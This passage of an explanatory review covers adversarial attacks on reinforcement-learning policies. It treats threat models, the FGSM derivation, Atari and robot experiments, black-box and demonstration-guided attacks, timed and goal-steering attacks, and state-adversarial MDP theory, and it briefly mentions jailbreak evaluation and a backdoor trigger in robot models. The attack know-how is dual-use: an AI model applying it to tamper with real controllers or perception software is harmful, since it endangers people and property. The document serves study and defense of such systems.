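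An experimenter then finds an attack that changes 100 of the values by 0.05 each and lowers the average score by 15 points. The l2 size of the change is √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is within report A's limit, so report A's claim is false. The l∞ size is 0.05, five times report B's limit, so the experiment does not test report B's claim.

A different attack could have the opposite result. Changing all 28,224 values by 0.01 is within report B's limit, but the change has an l2 size of 168 × 0.01 = 1.68, which exceeds report A's limit. If this attack also lowered the policy's score by 15 points, it would refute only report B. The attack's goal matters as much as its size limit, because an attack within both limits that changed the policy's action on most frames but lowered its score by only one point would refute neither report.

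Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to published work, counting an attack as a break only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. They still consider attacks outside it useful, because such attacks can show that the defense has limited practical value. Report B might be correct but offer little assurance to someone whose opponents can make larger changes to a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend these limits as precise enough to support steady progress.

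### Why attackers should be assumed to know the defense

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Barreno and colleagues followed this principle in 2006 when they treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge. In their 2010 paper, they preferred overestimating an attacker's capabilities to underestimating them. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a defense algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

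Secrets about a deployed model can leak too. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies put compressed models on smartphones, where someone may be able to recover the model's internals by reverse engineering. An attacker could do the same to the model on a drone they buy or capture.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface to a system. White-box testing serves a different purpose, which is to measure the worst case. A defense that withstands every white-box attack within its budget also withstands black-box attacks within that budget, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues accept, however, that preparing for the worst case may not justify any loss of performance on ordinary inputs if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

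An attacker who knows the defense can design an attack to defeat it, called an adaptive attack. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each input value affects the output. Some defenses flatten or scramble the gradient, a problem called gradient masking. Standard attacks then fail even though the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the defense can estimate the missing information by querying the model, or calculate the gradient of a different loss function. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few such adjustments broke most early defenses.

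Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. One earlier paper used such an attacker to show that some defenses failed even against an attacker this weak. Its authors now regret not making that purpose explicit and ask others not to cite the paper to justify such weak tests.

The 2019 guidelines also list checks for faulty experiments. A larger budget should make attacks succeed more often, and a large enough budget should make them succeed every time. Attacks that use gradients should generally beat attacks that don't. The results of these checks can be harder to interpret for policies. If a robot performs well when an attacker replaces its whole camera image, the attack code may be faulty, or the robot may be relying on its other sensors. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, and note that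 some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy every item on it.

#### What can stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a key secret. Carlini and colleagues say that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution.

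A fixed secret would not protect a learned policy. If a drone's designers added the same hidden offset to every motor command, an attacker who could calculate the original commands would find the offset by subtraction. A policy's parameters also make a poor key, because replacing them means training a new policy. Barreno and colleagues doubted that defenders gain much from hiding the training data, since attackers usually have some prior knowledge of the problem.

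### Do authors state their threat models, and can readers compare the results?

Some recent papers on attacks against policies state all three parts. He and colleagues describe the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities under separate labels, although they leave the values of ε to an appendix. They also say their white-box assumptions are easy to satisfy in the real world because an attacker can typically see the policy's observations, actions and rewards. That may be true of a simulator, but a stranger watching a robot would not normally see its sensor readings.

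Evidence about the wider field is indirect and comes mostly from work on language models. *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a 2025 review of attacks on software agents built on language models, found 77 papers that state the attacker's access. Of these, 51.9% assume query access only and 27.3% assume no access to the model. These figures do not measure how many papers omit this information. The review also concludes that assumptions about access depend on which part of the system is under attack rather than on the attacker's resources. For example, a researcher studying corrupted training data assumes access to training.

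*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines jailbreaking, in which people try to get a language model to produce content it should refuse. It finds that the probabilistic threat models central to influential work on machine learning security are still largely absent from jailbreaking tests. According to the paper, researchers should define what counts as success, which attack goals are of interest, and what resources and constraints apply. *RedPhys* has a similar requirement for anyone who adds an attack or defense to its platform, so that comparisons remain interpretable.

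Even complete threat models do not make success rates comparable. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, reject direct comparisons between attacks with different threat models or objectives. Their survey of robotics includes two such attacks on vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. One uses a small visual patch and reduces task success by up to 100% in simulation. The other corrupts the model during training so that a later trigger makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, and it succeeds 58.4% of the time on average.

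These figures do not show that the patch is the more dangerous attack. The patch succeeds if the robot fails in any way, such as by dropping a cup, while the other attack must produce one particular behavior. The patch attacker needs access to the camera's view, and the other attacker needs access to the training process. The figures also summarize results differently, since one is a maximum and the other an average.

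Pooling results from many papers does not remove these differences. *FRAME* (2025), which presents a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, found that digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field it covered. An average over both would therefore depend partly on how many papers of each kind the reviewers collected. Labels can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe EDPA, a patch attack that its designers call "model-agnostic" because it does not depend on how the robot's model produces actions. The attacker still needs access to the internal representations of the model's image encoder, so the attack is not fully black-box.

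## How does the small-perturbation attack on a policy work?

For each number in the observation, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would make the policy less likely to choose its top-ranked action, then shifts the number slightly in that direction. In February 2017, Huang and colleagues published the first study to use such perturbations against fully trained policies. Earlier work had interfered with agents during training. It was uncertain whether a method from image classification would work on policies, because a policy gathers its own training data by acting, and two policies trained on the same game may therefore rely on different features of the screen.

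### Deriving the attack from a linear function

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised the method, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from a model that is only a weighted sum of its inputs, g(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by Σwᵢηᵢ. If no entry may change by more than ε, the attacker can treat each entry separately, raising it by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

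η = ε sign(w),

and it raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the rise is εmn.

The factor n makes the attack dangerous. Suppose a model has 28,224 inputs, as the Atari policies do, and every weight has size 0.1. Changing each input by 0.001 in the right direction moves the output by 2.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 0.017.

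A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular input one can approximate it by one. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a network with parameters θ gets worse for input x and correct answer y. Its gradient, ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss rises as each input entry increases. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly ∇ₓJ · η, so the gradient takes the place of the weights:

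η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

A computer can calculate the gradient in one backward pass through the network, which is why the method is fast.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and this explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that they lie on different pieces, with significantly more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the explanation, but the method still works as long as the sign of the gradient indicates well enough which changes to the input do harm.

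### Choosing a loss when no answer is correct

A frame of Pong has no label for the correct paddle move, unlike a labeled photograph of a panda. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the policy plays well and treat its preferred action, a*, as correct. The loss is then −log π(a*|x), which grows as the probability of that action falls.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already recommended the same substitution for image classifiers, but for a different reason. A classifier they trained on FGSM images made with the true labels scored better on such images than on clean ones. They concluded that the alteration was so predictable that the classifier could learn to infer the true label from it.

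The attack needs one more adjustment for policies trained with deep Q-networks (DQN). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, the return expected after taking it, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the input almost never changes that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each value by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, Q-values of 2.0 for moving up, 1.5 for staying still and 0.5 for moving down become probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. These probabilities change smoothly with the input. The attacker uses them only to compute the perturbation, and the policy under attack still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

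This loss lowers the probability of moving up, but that may only raise the probability of staying still, which in this example is nearly as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu et al., 2017) proposed a loss that instead raises the probability of the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. The attack also tries several step sizes along the gradient and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, it did more damage than the earlier 2017 attack.

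The new loss probably explains only part of the improvement. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested an attack that generates random perturbations, without using gradients, and keeps the most harmful one. It also beat the 2017 attack, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from checking candidates against the Q-values before using one.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

The sign formula is the best choice for a linear function under an l∞ budget. Huang and colleagues also derived versions for the l2 and l1 norms. To compare them, they started from the perturbation that changes all d entries by ε and gave each attacker a budget equal to its size in the relevant norm:

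- l∞, budget ε: change every entry by ε, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- l2, budget ε√d: change each entry in proportion to its gradient, η = ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂.
- l1, budget εd: take the entries with the largest gradients in order and push each as far as it can go, until the budget runs out.

Suppose an input has three entries, the gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) and ε is 0.01.

| Norm | Budget | Perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
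|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.010 | +0.010, −0.010, +0.010 | 0.0110 |
| l2 | 0.017 | +0.015, −0.007, +0.005 | 0.0121 |
| l1 | 0.030 | +0.030, 0, 0 | 0.0180 |

The l1 attacker achieves the largest predicted rise here, and the same ordering holds in general. Any perturbation within the l∞ budget also fits the matching l2 budget, and any within the l2 budget fits the matching l1 budget. For the same ε, an l1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the other two, and others besides. In the Atari results, l1 attacks did the most damage for a given ε, but the comparison favours them because of this wider choice.

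### What a budget of 0.001 allows

The Atari input has 84 by 84 by 4 values, so d is 28,224 and its square root is 168. With ε = 0.001, the l∞ attacker may change every value by a thousandth of the range from black to white. The l2 budget is 0.168, enough to change a single value by about a sixth of that range. The l1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn about 28 values from black to white, or seven pixels in each of the four stacked frames if spread evenly.

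Changing a few pixels can matter a great deal in Pong because the ball is tiny. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the best l1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point.

The l∞ perturbation is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. Such an image stores brightness in whole steps of about 0.0039, nearly four times the perturbation budget. For example, a pixel at level 128 of 255 reaches the network as 0.5020, and the attack raises it to 0.5030, equivalent to level 128.26. If any later stage stores the image in 8-bit form, rounding returns the value to 128 and removes the perturbation. To show how small the change is, Huang and colleagues note that the altered and original inputs become identical once converted to 8-bit images.

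A change that 8-bit encoding erases cannot come from a doctored screen, an object in front of a camera or an altered image file. The attacker has to make it after the encoding, in the decimal numbers that the software prepares for the network. They might do this by tampering with the preprocessing code, for example, but that requires a foothold inside the system. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered panda is different because they set its budget at the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

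An attacker with such a foothold may have easier options. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) point out that anyone who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need to compute perturbations, because overwriting the memory is enough to ruin the agent's performance. The 2017 attack comes close to requiring this access because it alters all four stacked frames, three of which are already in memory when the policy chooses its action.

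Tekgul and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the agent's memory but not change it. In one version of the attack, the attacker uses the policy's parameters to compute a single pattern in advance, then adds it to every frame before the frame is stored in memory. With an l∞ bound of 0.01, their attacks reduced the returns of agents playing Breakout, Freeway and Pong by up to 100%. That bound is about two and a half 8-bit steps, so 8-bit encoding would not erase the pattern.

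### The results on four Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C; the last two produce a probability for each action directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting parameters. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, though some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, produced only one. They averaged each policy's score over ten rollouts, or complete runs of the game.

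Small perturbations significantly lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. An l∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially to l∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The evidence that the policies are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of algorithms. The policies were vulnerable in all twelve combinations of game and algorithm, but each comparison between algorithms rests on at most three policies per algorithm. All the policies used the same network architecture, so the experiment could not show whether a different architecture would have resisted the attack better.

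### Attacking a policy without its parameters

In the experiments described so far, the attacker computes gradients from the victim's own parameters. Huang and colleagues also tested two black-box attackers, who train a substitute policy and rely on its perturbations transferring to the victim. The first knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, but not the random starting parameters. The second does not know the algorithm or its settings either. To simulate these attackers, the researchers computed perturbations from one of their successful policies and applied them to another. The two policies were trained with the same algorithm for the first attacker and with different algorithms for the second.

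The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but perturbations computed from a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered scores significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. Under an l1 budget, these perturbations did nearly as much damage as ones computed from the victim itself for most combinations of game and algorithm. A plausible explanation is that the perturbation can add a false ball, and any policy that can play Pong has to respond to something that looks like a ball.

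*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) notes that both of these attackers still know the network's structure and have access to the training environment, and it presents an attacker with neither advantage. This attacker watches the victim play 500 episodes and trains a network to predict the victim's actions. The predictions were right 97% of the time for Pong and 86% for Space Invaders. The attacker then uses the predictor to compute perturbations and applies them only to the newest frame.

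The perturbations changed the victim's actions more often than random noise of the same size, but lowered its score barely more than the noise did. Zhao and colleagues concluded that researchers should have been using random noise as the baseline. They extended this criticism to earlier attacks, but their own attacker had no access to the victim's gradients, so their results cannot show that noise would match the white-box attacks. Their attacks also needed larger perturbations than the l2 budget of 0.168 worked out above, with a size of about 0.8 to make the Pong agent fail and at least 4.0 to affect the Space Invaders agent.

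An attacker who can query the victim does much better. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes a black-box attacker who can show the policy any image and see which action it takes. The attacker trains one network to estimate the return the victim will get under attack, and another to generate perturbations that lower this estimate. A third network simulates the environment, so the attacker needs fewer steps in the real one.

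This attack, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), cut the average score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. A white-box attack called PA-AD lowered the scores further, to 6, −21 and 443. The black-box attacker made 400,000 queries to the victim during preparation and none during the attack. An attacker could hardly send that many queries to someone else's robot, but could send them to a purchased copy that runs the same policy.

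### Learning an attack from 20 recorded episodes

In a 2026 study, Fan and colleagues attacked policies without querying them. The victims were safe-control policies, trained to earn reward while keeping a measure of danger, called the safety cost, below a limit. The attacker had 20 recordings of the victim's observations and actions during normal operation. Developers may release such recordings to help others train safe controllers.

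The attacker builds three models. The first estimates which situations the victim's safety limit rules out. To build it, the attacker trains a learner on the same task and compares its behaviour with the recordings. Situations that the learner gets into but the victim avoids are probably forbidden. The same process produces the second model, a surrogate policy that imitates the victim. The third, trained on consecutive steps in the recordings, predicts what will happen after a given action.

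The attacker chains the models together to estimate how a change to the current observation would alter the victim's action, and how unsafe the resulting state would be. The attacker then computes the gradient of this estimate with respect to the observation and takes 25 small sign steps, staying within ε of the original. This is the repeated form of FGSM described by Kurakin and colleagues, who found that repeated attacks on image classifiers usually did more harm than single steps but transferred less well to other models. An attack that depends on a surrogate could therefore easily have failed.

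Fan and colleagues compared their attack with others that had different access to the victim:

| Attack | Recordings of the victim | Gradients of its policy | Its critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | No | No |
| Demonstration-guided attack | Yes | No | No |
| MAD-MSE-PGD and Liu MAD | No | Yes | No |
| Max-cost and Max-reward | No | Yes | Yes |

The critics are networks that estimate future reward or safety cost. The two MAD attacks try to change the victim's action as much as possible, while Max-cost and Max-reward use the critics to steer it towards high cost or high reward. The table covers only access to the victim, but the demonstration-guided attacker also needs somewhere to train the learner and must know the task's reward, so its requirements are still stricter than those of Zhao and colleagues.

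#### Results in 15 conditions

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with three budgets each. In two tasks, a car or drone had to circle without crossing a boundary. In two others, it had to run along a corridor without leaving it or speeding. In the fifth, a car had to drive along a road at no more than 10 kilometres an hour. The demonstration-guided attack raised the safety cost more than random noise did in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat both attacks that used the victim's critics.

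At the largest perturbation budgets, the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step episode rose from 0.1 to 257 in the car's corridor task and from zero to 256 in the drone's. In the road task, unsafe steps rose from almost none to about 12, but the average return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator watching the reward would have noticed little.

The count of 12 in 15 looks somewhat generous for two reasons. First, for the circling drone, Fan and colleagues chose a range of budgets in which the total cost rises with the budget. Larger budgets ended up to 94% of episodes early, which lowered the total even though the drone was unsafe more of the time. Second, when they attacked more independently trained victims on the car and drone tasks, the attack that used recordings of the victim itself beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions.

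Recordings of a different policy for the same task worked at least as well, beating noise in 25 of those 33 conditions. So withholding recordings of a deployed controller offers little protection if someone else has published recordings of a safe controller for the same task. Fan and colleagues did not test transfer between tasks or between machines that respond differently to the same commands.

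#### The robot trial

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. An encoder compresses the robot's camera image to 128 numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's measured speed and rate of turn. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by at most 0.1. In the table below, cost is the share of a 300-step run in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track.

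| Attack | Access to the victim | Runs ending off the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Liu MAD, through the surrogate | Recordings | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| MAD-MSE-PGD, through the surrogate | Recordings | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Demonstration-guided | Recordings | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Max-cost | Cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
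| MAD-MSE-PGD | Policy gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Demonstration-guided, with gradients | Policy gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Random noise of the same size had no measurable effect, so Zhao and colleagues' objection does not apply here. The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not alternate attacked and normal runs. Still, the demonstration-guided attack did more damage than the other two surrogate attacks in every session where they ran together.

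For the trial, Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised the perception software and can edit the encoder's output directly, without fooling the camera. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers greatly reduced what an attacker must know about the victim, but this attacker needs the same kind of access inside the system as one who changes Atari pixels by a thousandth.

#### Which defenses helped

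Fan and colleagues ran their attack against policies that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it learns. State-adversarial regularization penalizes it during training if its choice of actions changes much when the observation changes slightly. The table gives the average safety cost per episode with a budget of 0.10:

| Victim's training | Car, circling | Drone, circling | Drone, corridor |
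|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training against Max-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training against Max-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularization, version kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularization, version klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularization, version klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Adversarial training gave modest protection at best, and in the drone's corridor task the adversarially trained policies did worse than the undefended one. Testing only with random noise would have hidden this weakness. In the car's circling task, adversarial training reduced the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but it protected less well against stronger attacks.

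Regularization reduced the harm from the attack in every task, but it could also reduce the policy's return when there was no attack. In the drone's corridor task without an attack, the klmc policy's return was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy. Fan and colleagues excluded the klmr policy from that task because it earned almost no reward. They tested only one trained policy for each entry in the table, so the differences between versions may not replicate.

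The owner of the recordings could also spoil them before release by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. The effect was unpredictable in the drone's corridor task, where the cost under attack ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its level with clean recordings. Spoiling helped fairly consistently in the drone's circling task, but it made the recordings much less useful to honest users, whose imitations of the controller scored at most 387 instead of 740.

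A wide safety margin offered some protection without any special defense. Some policies for the car's corridor task were trained with a different algorithm and drove more slowly, with returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster policy. They incurred no safety cost at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their gradients. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, versus 257 for the faster policy.

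## What changes when the attack runs over many steps?

Over many steps, an attacker can turn small errors into large losses, because each action affects the situations the policy will face next. Suppose an attack gives the racing drone a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each decision. At 90 decisions a second, the drone has about a 40% chance of surviving the first second. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as a difference between attacks on policies and attacks in supervised learning, which is how most image classifiers are trained.

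Some errors do not compound. In Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far side of the screen can usually get back in time. A designer can therefore infer little about the damage to a whole episode from a limit on the change to each input, because the damage also depends on the attacker's timing and goal.

### Choosing when to attack

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested whether an attacker could alter fewer frames of Pong and still defeat the policy. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.001. Altering only every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, was not very effective.

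The next attack chose which frames to alter using the victim's value function, which estimates the return the policy can expect from the current frame. It altered a frame only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, a sign that the policy was close to scoring. It altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than the evenly spaced attack. Both attacks had the same budget and altered nearly the same number of frames, so timing explains the difference. However, the experiment covered only one game and one training algorithm, and the attacker needs the value function, which a deployed controller may not include.

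In another test, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. If the same were true of the racing drone, an attacker would have about 110 milliseconds for each calculation instead of 11.

Careful timing helps an attacker more in some tasks than in others. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned attacker decides when to jam a conventional feedback controller. In two simple tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, it started jamming immediately and needed no less jamming time than an attacker that always starts immediately. On a simulated quadrotor, it waited briefly, often split its jamming into separate bursts, and caused a crash in every episode. A simpler attacker that jammed immediately in one block needed 2.7 times as much jamming and succeeded only 58% of the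 time.

Some benchmarks now vary the frequency of attacks. *ARB4WM* (2026) includes attacks on every n-th frame, partly to find the lowest frequency that destabilizes an agent. Kos and Song's result suggests that testing on a fixed schedule can underestimate an attacker who picks the right moments.

### Steering a policy toward another goal

An attacker may gain more from controlling a policy than from making it fail. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that carries goods from a port to a sorting centre. A thief could alter the vehicle's sensor data to make it deliver the goods to the thief's own property.

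The researchers tested this idea on eight DQN policies that played Pong well. The attacker wanted the ball to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not the opponent returned it. The researchers placed a second network in front of each policy to perturb the screen. They then trained the pair as a single policy on the attacker's reward, changing only the second network's parameters.

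Over 40,000 frames, the undisturbed policies hit the middle about 100 times while trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as policies trained from scratch to hit it. The perturbations had an l2 size of at most 2.8, about 17 times the budget of 0.168 in the earlier Atari example. They were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they would not interfere with a human player. The attacker's score rose as the limit increased from zero to 0.28, but results varied more above 2.8, perhaps because training became unstable.

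A simpler attack chose a target action for each frame and used FGSM to push the victim towards it. It performed about as well as the trained attack against five policies that the researchers had trained, producing the target action 86% to 95% of the time. It did worse than the trained attack against three OpenAI policies with longer training, producing the target action only 49% to 61% of the time.

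To train the perturbation network, the attacker in this study needs the victim's gradients and access to the same game. If the owner updates the policy, the attacker has to retrain the network.

### Breaking safety limits while the reward holds up

In Fan and colleagues' road task, unsafe steps increased while the return barely fell. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in teams of policies. In one of their tests, six policies worked together on a simulated robot-hand task, and the attacker could change each value in some of the policies' observations by at most 0.06.

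Their attack first chooses actions for the compromised policies. It looks for those with the highest predicted safety cost, assuming the other policies do their best to compensate. It then searches for perturbations within the budget that make the compromised policies take those actions. The table shows the results for a team trained with an algorithm called MAPPO-Lag, with three of the six policies compromised:

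| Attack | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| Largest change in action (MAD) | 614.7 | 0.0 |
| Highest predicted cost (Max-cost) | 623.5 | 18.6 |
| Highest predicted cost, allowing for the others' response | 626.6 | 21.4 |

The last two attacks slightly raised the reward. The attack that tried to change the actions as much as possible caused no safety cost, so how much the actions change is a poor guide to this kind of harm. The new attack's lead over Max-cost is less certain, because the reported spread around each average is more than 9 points.

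The attack needs full access to the policies and critics. It also took about 0.6 seconds per step, far too long to attack a machine that acts as quickly as the racing drone.

Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the added safety cost. For a single step, the limit grows in proportion to the perturbation budget. For a whole episode, it also includes a term that grows with the square of the budget, because altered actions lead the team into situations it would otherwise rarely meet. In the experiments, however, a larger budget did not always cause more harm.

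### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave these attacks a common mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), written (S, A, B, R, p, γ). It adds B to the states S, actions A, reward function R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ of an ordinary MDP. B limits the attacker by assigning each true state s a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states that the attacker may present in place of s. With an l∞ budget of ε, for example, B(s) contains every state ŝ for which ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε.

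The attacker is a function ν (nu) that selects one state ν(s) from B(s) for each true state s. The policy then draws an action a with probability π(a|ν(s)). As in the attacks described earlier, the next state and the reward depend on the true state. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent earns R(s, a, s′).

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's function ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. FGSM against a frozen network fits this assumption, because the same input always produces the same perturbation. A partially observable MDP cannot represent such an attacker, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, while the attacker chooses observations to exploit a particular policy.

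Let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from state s when a fixed policy π faces the strongest attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

Ṽ(s) = min Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)], with the minimum over all ŝ in B(s).

For each observation ŝ that the attacker could present, the equation adds the immediate reward from the resulting actions to the discounted value of the next state. The attacker picks the observation with the lowest total. An attacker who only tries to change the current action would miss some opportunities, such as letting the policy earn a reward now because that leads it to a state where it will earn little later.

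When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which the actions are the observations shown to the victim and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. There is therefore a strongest attack that needs neither memory nor randomness. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves a similar result for attackers who maximize safety cost or task reward.

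If the problem has only a few states, one can find Ṽ by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. For larger problems, researchers can train the attacker with reinforcement learning, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

The model also lets the attacker choose when to act, provided B(s) includes s, because the attacker can then leave an observation unchanged. The model does not limit how many observations the attacker can alter. To add such a limit, a designer would have to include in the state how many alterations the attacker has left.

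### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, S1, S2 and S3. In each state the agent can stay or move on, and moving on takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. It earns 1 for moving on from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The attacker may present any of the three states at any time.

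Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 on every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker can reduce this to zero by showing the agent a false state. When the agent is in S1, it sees S2, so it stays and earns nothing. When it is in S2 or S3, it sees S1, so it moves on and earns nothing.

The table compares this policy with others. The first five rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two from solving the same equation for other probabilities.

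| Policy | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally optimal, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normally optimal, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9, under attack | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
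| Stay with probability 0.97, under attack | 56.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 |

A policy that tosses a coin to choose between staying and moving on earns 50 from every state. The attacker can't lower this by changing the observation, because the policy ignores it. Policies that always stay or always move on also ignore the observation, but each makes the wrong choice in at least one state. Randomizing lets the agent earn some reward in all three states without knowing which one it is in.

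This example has eight deterministic memoryless policies. The six whose action depends on the observation earn nothing under attack, and neither of the other two does as well as the coin toss from every state. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Randomness stops helping if the attacker can predict the coin.

#### No policy is best from every state

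An optimal policy, in the usual sense, does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. In this example, no memoryless policy does. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must always stay, no matter which state the attacker shows it. It then earns nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. In the last two rows of the table, raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.97 helps an agent that starts in S2 and hurts one that starts in S1. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the result to games with several agents.

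Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might avoid this problem. Memory does help an agent that knows it starts in S1, because it can move on once and then stay forever, ignoring the attacker, for a return of 100. But *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three states to prove that even a policy with memory may not be best from every start. To earn 100, the agent's first move must be to move on if it starts in S1 and to stay if it starts in S2, but the attacker can show it the same observation in both cases.

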